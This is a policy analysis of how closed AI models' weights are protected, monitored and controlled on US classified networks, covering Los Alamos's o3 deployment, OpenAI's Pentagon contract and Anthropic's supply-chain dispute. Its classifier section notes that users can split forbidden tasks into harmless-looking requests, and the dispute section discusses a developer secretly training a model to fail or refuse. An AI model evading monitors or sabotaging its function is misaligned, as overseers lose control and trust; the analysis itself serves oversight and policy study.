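FedRAMP, a government-wide programme for cloud services that handle unclassified data, lets agencies reuse one security assessment instead of each doing its own. The Defense Department, which the current administration calls the War Department, adds its own scale of impact levels. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* describes these as security classifications for cloud systems under the Defense Information Systems Agency, the department's IT agency. The agency approves a cloud service for a level, but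 each military office still needs its own authorizing official to approve what it builds on that service.

Level 6 is for information up to Secret and Level 7 is for "highly restricted data", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) calls Level 7 "semi-official", so a developer whose model will run at that level should ask which official approved the system and under what rules.

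Anyone who can reach classified data must hold a security clearance, granted after a background investigation, and must need that particular information for their work. A company needs a clearance for its premises before it can keep classified material there. The most sensitive intelligence stays in rooms with alarms, strong walls and protection against eavesdropping.

In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Of these, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which develops Grok, are best known for closed models. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts.

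The department has a platform for unclassified work called GenAI.mil. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the platform added an OpenAI product in August 2026 after months of security testing. The table shows where closed models are publicly reported to be approved or deployed.

| Approval or network | Data | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5 | Unclassified, from public material to sensitive national security data | ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil |
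| Defense Department, Impact Levels 6 and 7 | Up to Secret, and highly restricted data | Models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | Up to Top Secret | Gemini |
| Energy Department's classified network at Los Alamos | Nuclear weapons research | OpenAI's o3 |

### What these controls do for the weights

A background investigation looks for debts, foreign ties, past crimes and anything else that might lead someone to betray government secrets. This also helps protect a developer's model, because someone who would sell secrets to a foreign government would probably sell a model too. But an administrator who would never take a classified report home might think of a commercial model as just another program and see little harm in taking a copy.

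Clearances also sometimes fail at their main purpose, which is to protect classified information. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance and administrator access when he copied a large collection of National Security Agency documents in 2013. NIST's catalogue includes a stronger control, dual authorization, under which two people must approve a sensitive action, but each agency decides which actions need it. An agency might require two people to approve deleting an audit log but overlook the model's files. A developer could ask the agency to require dual authorization for copying those files, which would add little work because administrators rarely need to copy a model by hand.

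Classified systems also record more of what administrators do than ordinary office networks do. Reviewers check these logs for signs of spying, such as an analyst opening reports on countries outside her job. Theft of a model could look like routine maintenance, because servers read all the weight files each time the model starts and engineers copy them when they add a machine. Reviewers could set an alert for any unexpected program that opens the files, but the developer would have to tell them which programs to expect.

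Controls on portable drives are more useful, because they work regardless of what a file contains. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, leaked hundreds of thousands of documents after copying them from a Secret network onto discs. The Defense Department then restricted who could write to removable media. The law firm's dishonest administrator would probably find the ports disabled on such a network. Agencies also generally treat a disk from a classified machine as classified, even if it holds only a commercial model, and destroy it when it fails.

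These rules do less to protect the model while it is being moved onto the classified network. Someone has to bring it onto an isolated network, often after checking it for malware on a separate computer. A copy left on that computer, or on the drive used for the transfer, is as useful to a thief as the one on the classified server. The approval for the classified network doesn't automatically cover that computer or drive, so the developer should ask who wipes them and when.

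### Evidence the developer's staff may not see

Secrecy would make it harder for the developer to investigate a theft of the weights. The logs of a classified system are usually classified too, so the developer's ordinary security team can't read them. Employing a few people with security clearances solves only part of the problem, because the agency also decides who needs to know.

If one of the developer's cleared engineers learns that somebody has copied the weights, she may be unable to give the details to her manager or the company's lawyers and directors if they have no clearance. Classification also limits a contractual right to audit, because the auditor would need a clearance and might have to leave the notes in the building.

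The contract could instead require the agency to send an unclassified notice, which might state only that a copy of a named model left the agency's control on a certain date. The developer could then start looking for the stolen copy and withhold the next version until the agency had fixed the problem, without learning anything about the network or what people used it for.

Deletion is harder to check. If an agency trains the model further on classified documents, the new weights may contain traces of them, so the agency would have to treat those weights as classified. It couldn't return them to the developer, and the developer's uncleared employees couldn't watch them being destroyed. The developer would have to accept the agency's word or send someone with the right clearance.

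### Cloud companies as custodians

In a classified cloud region, the cloud company's cleared staff run the machines, so OpenAI or Anthropic has to trust another company with a working copy of its weights. Amazon, Microsoft and Google describe their roles mainly for customers who worry about their data, but the descriptions also give some indication of who has the model.

According to AWS's Bedrock documentation, AWS copies each developer's model into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, their logs or customers' prompts. AWS presents this as a privacy guarantee for customers, but it also means that AWS has everything needed to run the model and the developer can't monitor the copy. The Nitro hardware should make it harder for AWS staff to read weights in memory.

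Microsoft's documentation for its OpenAI service similarly states that Microsoft hosts the models in its own Azure cloud and that the service does not interact with services OpenAI operates. This makes Microsoft the custodian, though the statement doesn't identify which Microsoft employees can open the model files.

Both companies wrote these statements about their ordinary cloud services. The division of work is probably much the same in a classified region, which has no internet connection and so must be at least as separate from the developer. A developer negotiating with either company would still want it to state in writing how many administrators can reach the files and who employs them.

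Google makes Gemini and sells the cloud it runs on, so it has no outside developer to satisfy. Shirodkar announced the air-gapped product's Secret and Top Secret authorisation but did not discuss access to the weights. Google's service terms reserve the operation of Gemini in that product to Google, so its cleared staff, or people working for it, would normally administer the model, though the government may guard the site.

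A developer has good reasons to prefer that a cloud company, rather than a government office, guard its weights. Amazon and Microsoft employ large security teams. They have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, so they would lose money if the weights leaked. Each runs the same service for many agencies, so there are fewer copies of the weights than if each agency installed its own. However, an attacker who gets into one cloud region may find several developers' models there.

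More organisations are gaining access to such regions. AWS launched a Secret cloud for industry's classified work in June 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). If AWS offers closed models there, defence contractors would presumably use them through an interface, as agencies do, and never hold the weights. They could still train a similar model on the answers, so the developer would want to limit how many questions each account can ask.

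A platform's design can accidentally limit how quickly users can collect a model's answers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an official's complaint that GenAI.mil had no API access and could not be used to build agents. These restrictions frustrated the official, who was much more productive with Claude at home, but they also make collecting millions of answers very slow.

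Vincent's article also reports that the Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute about limits on military use, the largest known removal of a closed model from classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimated on September 10, 2026 that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and expected to finish by the end of the month. Work on Maven, a military intelligence system built on Palantir's software, had moved months earlier. Its users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT, as well as Grok, which Michael said they found much faster.

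However, Michael was describing the work, and a host can stop using a model without deleting it. Whoever hosted Claude would still have to remove it from servers, spare machines and backups, and might have a reason to keep it if another agency was still a customer. Anthropic, which was in court with the department at the time, would have to rely on the host or on its own cleared staff to find out whether any copies remained.

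### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Much more is public about how OpenAI's weights reached Los Alamos. On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's latest o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering, on its newest supercomputer, Venado. The laboratory planned to move the machine to a classified network and share it with researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) added that the company would work with Microsoft and deploy "o1 or another o-series model".

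OpenAI's model weights arrived at the laboratory in May 2025. Joshua Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Vox, April 2026) reports that OpenAI personnel brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Keating didn't visit the laboratory until January 2026, and he doesn't identify who described the delivery to him. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI mentions the briefcases in its announcements, so this detail rests on his secondhand account.

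On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, published nearly the same text. The three laboratories share Venado, which has 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU. Their planned work includes studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Thom Mason, Los Alamos's director, called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

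The sources differ on when Venado joined the classified network. Keating dates the move to August, while the laboratory wrote in August that it had happened "earlier this year". If Keating is right, the weights spent about three months before the move on a machine that scientists were using for a wide range of research. According to Vox, the laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet, so the machine was still protected. The armed escort came before the classified work, and the briefcases held no government secrets. The escort is the only publicly reported measure in this case that was clearly meant mainly to protect the weights.

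OpenAI's announcement promises a "careful and selective review" of uses in nuclear security, and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with clearances. Those researchers might be able to examine evidence of a theft, but OpenAI doesn't describe that as part of their role. The announcements also leave out the main security terms:

- whether OpenAI encrypted the files in the briefcases, and who has the key
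- which administrators can open the files on Venado
- whether Microsoft kept any role after the installation
- how soon the laboratory must report a suspected leak, and what it would owe OpenAI
- when the laboratory must delete the model, and who checks

NVIDIA's blueprint for protecting weights with encrypted memory uses AMD or Intel processors, but Venado has NVIDIA's own Arm-based ones. Unless OpenAI arranged other protection, the weights are probably readable in Venado's memory, and their security depends on the machine's administrators.

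Those people do not work directly for the government, because a private company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for NNSA. Since Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department, the Defense Department's impact levels don't apply to Venado either. The Energy Department uses its own approvals and clearances to protect government information. Researchers at the other two laboratories presumably need only an interface to the model. Keating reports that users reach it from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT.

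The laboratory would find it hard to give up the model. Gary Grider, its director for high performance computing, told Keating that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". This dependence gives OpenAI some influence. Although it can't switch off o3 remotely, it can refuse to supply newer weights if it is unhappy with the security of the old ones.

A theft of o3 would also harm OpenAI less now than in 2025, because OpenAI has since released several newer generations. The risk rises again each time the laboratory receives a replacement. Los Alamos planned two new AI supercomputers for summer 2026, Mission and Vision, partly because moving Venado to the secure network had cut off some ongoing research. One was for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. If OpenAI supplies models for both, it will have two more installations to protect, and the less sensitive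 one may have weaker controls even if it holds the same weights.

Venado will also need replacing, possibly as early as 2027. It was built in 2024, and according to Keating, a supercomputer at Los Alamos now lasts three to five years. The laboratory will have its own strict rules for destroying the drives, because they will have held nuclear weapons data. For once, the government, which wants its data destroyed, and the developer, which wants the weights destroyed, have almost the same interest.

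### What Congress has ordered

Accreditation does not require an agency to protect a model for the developer's sake, but Congress has begun to require protection for the weights themselves. In Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to develop a cybersecurity and physical security framework for AI that the department acquires. The section defines that AI to include "numerical parameters (including model weights)" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

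The framework must address theft, insider threats, tampering and incident reporting. Its requirements must be proportional to the danger that a stolen or altered model would pose to national security or foreign policy. The strictest requirements on contractors cover the models that skilled attackers would most want, and must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks.

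Section 1513 applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. This would include both a model's developer and a separate cloud company that hosts the model. Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring, call the provision "an important first" and explain that the department has to write the framework into its purchasing regulations and its certification programme for contractors.

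Congress wants the framework to reduce risks to the department, so a developer's commercial losses count only indirectly. The department and the developer have similar interests in protecting a leading model, since a foreign army could use a stolen copy. If an older model were stolen, the developer might lose sales while the department saw little danger. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of stricter security against any slowdown in AI development.

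The purchasing rules would bind contractors, while the Defense Department's own administrators would be subject to the framework and internal policy. Section 1513 covers only that department, so it doesn't apply to OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos.

An older criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, forbids federal officers and employees to disclose companies' trade secrets that they learn through their work, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. That may deter an administrator, but the act doesn't set rules for how agencies store models. On a plain reading, it also doesn't cover Triad's staff at Los Alamos, who aren't government employees. Against them, a developer would have to rely on the general law against stealing trade secrets, which applies to everyone.

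### How far the department has carried out the law

Congress set no deadline for the Section 1513 framework and required only a status update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. A neighbouring provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the department until the same day to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. That policy must address model tampering and model extraction, among other threats. The department also had to send Congress a review of its AI security practices by August 31.

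About three weeks before that last deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* still described the review as due. None of these documents appears to be public. The department may have delivered some of them to the committees privately, but a developer can't yet ask a host to follow a published framework.

Congress wanted the framework to build on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defence contractors protect sensitive government information. Phase II of CMMC, which would have required outside assessments for many contracts, was due to start on November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on July 13. Contractors' own assessments under Phase I continue, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). In September the department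 was still reviewing contractors' suggestions for reform (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). A rule on weights that relied on CMMC would for now depend largely on contractors assessing themselves.

Some members of Congress want faster reporting. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and confirm every 90 days that the information is still accurate. They would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability within seven days of recognising it as such. The bill was still a proposal in October 2026. If it passes, the Secretary of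 Defense will have 180 days to issue the regulations.

U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 has similar language, counting unauthorised access to model weights as a reportable incident even if nobody takes a copy. The House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence act.

Banks and Gillibrand's bill would require the developer, as the contractor, to report a theft of weights to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. This works well if a thief breaks into the developer's own offices. But if a military administrator copies the weights from a classified server, the developer may have no way to learn of the theft unless the Pentagon tells it.

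## Defence contracts and what the developer can see of military use

A developer that relies on the Defense Department to tell it when a copy of its model is stolen also relies on the department to tell it how the armed forces use the model. In 2026 this reliance led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the department, while OpenAI signed a contract that it said solved the problem.

A developer can have limits on use, protection of the weights or the power to switch the model off without having the other two, though people who argue about these contracts often treat the three as one issue. Anthropic's terms limited what the military could do with Claude, but Anthropic couldn't see whether the military obeyed them and couldn't turn Claude off if it didn't. A developer whose own staff ran the servers could turn its model off within minutes, even if its contract allowed every lawful use.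 Neither arrangement would stop an administrator from copying the weights. The public terms of the defence contracts mostly cover use and contain very little about protecting the weights.

### What OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department of War for classified networks on February 27, 2026. The public has only a heavily redacted contract document and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which gives the company's own account and quotes several clauses. The department may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols.

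OpenAI lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract clauses it quotes are narrower. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the clause would not stop the department from letting the model direct a weapon that no such rule covers. The clause on automated decisions covers only those that already require human approval. For intelligence work, the contract forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and lists laws that the department must follow.

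OpenAI argues that a later change in the law could not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published wording supports this only for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by its date, January 25, 2023. Elsewhere the contract refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date. The years given for some statutes are the years Congress passed them, and Congress has amended them since. An unpublished clause may specify which version applies.

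On March 2, after further talks, OpenAI announced two additions. The department may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, and it accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. The second addition closes a gap, because agencies can buy location records from data brokers that they might otherwise need a warrant to collect. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that happens as a side effect, for example when an American writes to a foreigner whom an agency is lawfully watching. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services, but the new clauses it quotes do not include this requirement.

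OpenAI relies on how it delivers the model as well as on the contract's wording. The model runs only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI provides no version without safety training, and it runs and updates the safety stack itself. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", a phrase that OpenAI doesn't define.

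OpenAI says a cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. This is convincing for a drone that must keep flying when an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection, or for a model in a data centre that chooses targets for many weapons at once. In those last two cases, the limit depends on the contract's wording about human control.

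OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, though it doesn't expect to need to. It would first have to find out about the breach. OpenAI hasn't published the termination clause, so it is unclear whether it could stop the service immediately or would have to keep working during a dispute, as many federal suppliers must.

### What a classifier can observe

OpenAI claims its set-up lets it "independently verify" that the department respects the red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. A classifier here is a program, often a small AI model, that scores prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use. It can block an exchange, record it for a person to review, or both. OpenAI doesn't say which of these its classifiers do on the classified network.

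A classifier can recognise many dangerous requests from the text alone, but OpenAI's limits depend mostly on facts outside the text. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones were at two addresses on the same night. The classifier can detect that somebody is tracking people, but it can't determine whether the phones belong to Americans, where the department got the data or whether anyone authorised the search. One request might break the March clauses, while another with the same wording might be routine foreign intelligence.

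The weapons clause is harder to check. A classifier may detect that the model ranked ten possible targets, but it can't detect what happens next. An officer could study the list for an hour, approve it in three seconds or let other software pass it straight to a weapon. Users can also split a task into requests that each look harmless.

Classifiers can therefore give OpenAI leads, but somebody would still have to ask the user what the request was for, and the department would have to answer. "Independently verify" is too strong a term for that process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. He was writing about a competitor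 hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his own company. He went too far, because the classifiers, if they block requests, can prevent some forbidden uses even when nobody at OpenAI learns of the attempt.

### Who reads the flags, and whom they may tell

OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify who reviews the exchanges that its classifiers flag. OpenAI's uncleared staff usually couldn't see those exchanges, just as they couldn't see other logs from a classified system. If department officials review them, OpenAI learns only what those officials choose to pass on. The company would have a much better source of information if its own cleared researchers did the reviewing, though they would still be limited to what the department lets them see.

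The cloud company, which OpenAI doesn't name, may also have a role. For OpenAI to run its own safety stack in a classified cloud, the cloud company would have to give OpenAI's staff more access than Amazon gives developers on Bedrock, or have its own employees run the software for OpenAI. Someone must also bring each update onto the isolated network, and the department would normally want to test it first, so OpenAI may control what an update contains but not when it takes effect.

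People with security clearances make a lifelong promise to the government not to give classified information to anyone who lacks a clearance or a need to know it. Breaking that promise can be a crime. Suppose a cleared OpenAI researcher reads a flagged exchange and concludes that a military unit is tracking Americans. She can raise it with the unit, with colleagues cleared for the same work and with the department's inspector general, but, as with a theft of the weights, she can't give the details to uncleared colleagues. Even saying that the unit broke the contract could disclose classified information if it reveals what the unit was doing. OpenAI's leaders might have to decide whether to end a major contract on the word of an employee who isn't allowed to explain her reasons.

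A contract could reduce this problem. The department could agree to give one senior OpenAI executive clearance for every programme that uses the model, or to release a monthly unclassified count of flagged exchanges and of those it had investigated. OpenAI may already have terms like these, but it hasn't published any.

### The contracts that The Intercept obtained

More of the defence contracts became public in September 2026 through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They cover the agreements the department signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported the awards in 2025 and described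 the companies' task as developing AI workflows for national security missions.

Under all four contracts, the companies and the department share information with each other. The companies may receive datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. They brief the department on how well their models perform, forecast the risks of future models and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google also agreed to give briefings on how America's adversaries use AI.

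These meetings give a developer some idea of what the military wants from its model and a chance to object to a plan before anyone carries it out. But the department decides what to present, and a briefing about future missions wouldn't reveal what one unit asked the model last week. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, raised the opposite concern, telling The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

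OpenAI's amendment of February 27 is the only document in the set that covers deployment on a classified network. It confirms that OpenAI will embed engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. An engineer who helps a command set up the model could learn more about its use than any classifier could detect. But her job is to make the system useful to that command, and she would find it awkward to investigate the people she works with.

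The government completely redacted the "System Oversight" section of the same amendment. That section could contain the missing rules on who reads the classifiers' flags, or it could cover the department's oversight of the system and give OpenAI no rights.

### Whether OpenAI accepted "minimal refusal rates"

Version P00003 of OpenAI's contract contains a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported the clause and the argument that followed over whether OpenAI had agreed to it.

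An agency can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A model that won't discuss weapons is also of little use to the people who maintain them. But a trained refusal is one of the few limits that work on an isolated network without anyone reporting to the developer. If OpenAI trained most refusals out of a military model, its red lines would depend more on the classifiers and the contract.

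OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause is in force. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told Biddle that it came from an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected it and that the signed contract omits it. There is some evidence against this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. On February 6 both sides signed a separate document indicating that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew that confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

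The February 6 signature may be on a different text with the same number, so OpenAI's explanation is possible. The documents are good evidence that the department wanted the clause, but they don't show whether OpenAI accepted it.

The table sets out the public terms of OpenAI's agreement that affect security, monitoring and control of the model.

| Subject | What is public | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
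| Security of the weights | Cloud only, with no copies on field devices; nothing on storage, copying or theft | OpenAI's description |
| Monitoring | OpenAI runs classifiers | OpenAI's description |
| Oversight | A section whose text the government redacted | Contract document from The Intercept |
| Changes to safeguards | OpenAI has "full discretion" over the safety stack | OpenAI's description |
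| Changes to the model | Request for "minimal refusal rates" | Contract version from Biddle; both parties deny that it is final |
| OpenAI staff on site | Engineers embedded with military commands | Contract document from The Intercept |
| Ending the service | OpenAI can terminate after a breach | OpenAI's description |

### The two limits that Anthropic would not drop

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's policy for those platforms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department raised no security concern about these limits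 for two years, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

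The department's main concern was who made the final decision. Emil Michael, its technology chief, wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since an exception would let the military do more than the contract allowed. But a commander has good reason not to want to depend on reaching a company by phone during an operation.

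Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. A developer that can't see prompts has few ways to learn about military use other than asking the contractor. Michael treated the question as grounds to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working.

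On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The department's chief information officer then told staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

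### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. In a March 17 declaration to the court, he called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude.

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in his own declaration that Anthropic only supplies the model to the department or its main contractor and can't "access, alter, or shut down" it afterwards. The installed model doesn't change by itself. Claude Gov has a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but the safeguard can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the department's prompts. The two limits at the centre of the dispute were therefore promises that Anthropic had no technical means to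 enforce.

This evidence comes from one side, but the department was well placed to contradict it and submitted nothing that did. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know, which is consistent with that lack of access.

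The government then changed its argument. In a second declaration, dated March 24, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off and wrote only about the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later told the court that access to an installed model was not the department's "true concern". Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. The government argued that Anthropic could secretly train the replacement to fail or refuse.

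Ramasamy answered that cloud companies and the department test every new version before approving it. Such tests help, but they can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The government's worry is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every closed model. Judge Lin recorded that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining claim was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

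OpenAI's agreement weakens the technical argument. Bot Mutiny reports that Michael held Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" against the company. OpenAI says it controls the guardrails on the classified network and keeps updating them. If its classifiers can block requests, OpenAI has more power over a running military system than Anthropic had. The department could reply that OpenAI accepted its "all lawful purposes" term, but that is a difference in the contract and in trust, and doesn't make OpenAI's technology safer.

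A technical means of shutting the model down might not have helped Anthropic much. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't cooperate while agencies phased Claude out, although Anthropic had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. A developer that shut down a model during a war would face the same kind of threat, whatever its contract allowed.

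### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under one of the statutes. In its brief to that court, Anthropic (2026) distinguished the two designations by their legal authority. The different wording of the statutes largely explains the different results.

The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to or otherwise subvert a system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled that the statute is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. As evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage, she cited an email Michael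 sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, the two judges in the majority read "manipulate" as to arrange, operate or control with skill. They considered what Anthropic does and did not require a bad motive.

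The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it has no kill switch. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber", a phrase Bot Mutiny quotes from the opinion. This is a better argument than Michael's original one, because a military that never updated its models would soon fall behind. The judges had shown their concern at the hearing in May, where Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

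Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", so Congress must have meant deliberate and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Her warning is persuasive because the majority's reading treats a limit on use as a power to switch the model off. If a developer may train its next model to refuse a task, the department can argue that the developer may "deny" the model's function, even if it announced the refusal in advance and can't access any installed copy. OpenAI's refusal to remove its safeguards could fit that description too. Supporters of the ruling can reply that announcing the refusal doesn't help a soldier who needs the task done, but that is a better reason to buy a different model than to label the supplier a security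 risk.

The two courts disagree less about the statutes than their results suggest. Bot Mutiny notes that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts do conflict on free speech, since the D.C. Circuit majority found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying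 on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to a narrower purpose. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the department may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law.

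### The slow move to other suppliers

Even the department, which had the practical power to switch Claude off, needed more than six months to do so. In March the US command responsible for the Middle East was still using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. Some classified work still depended on Claude when Michael gave his estimate of progress on September 10, just over a week after the original 180 days ran out.

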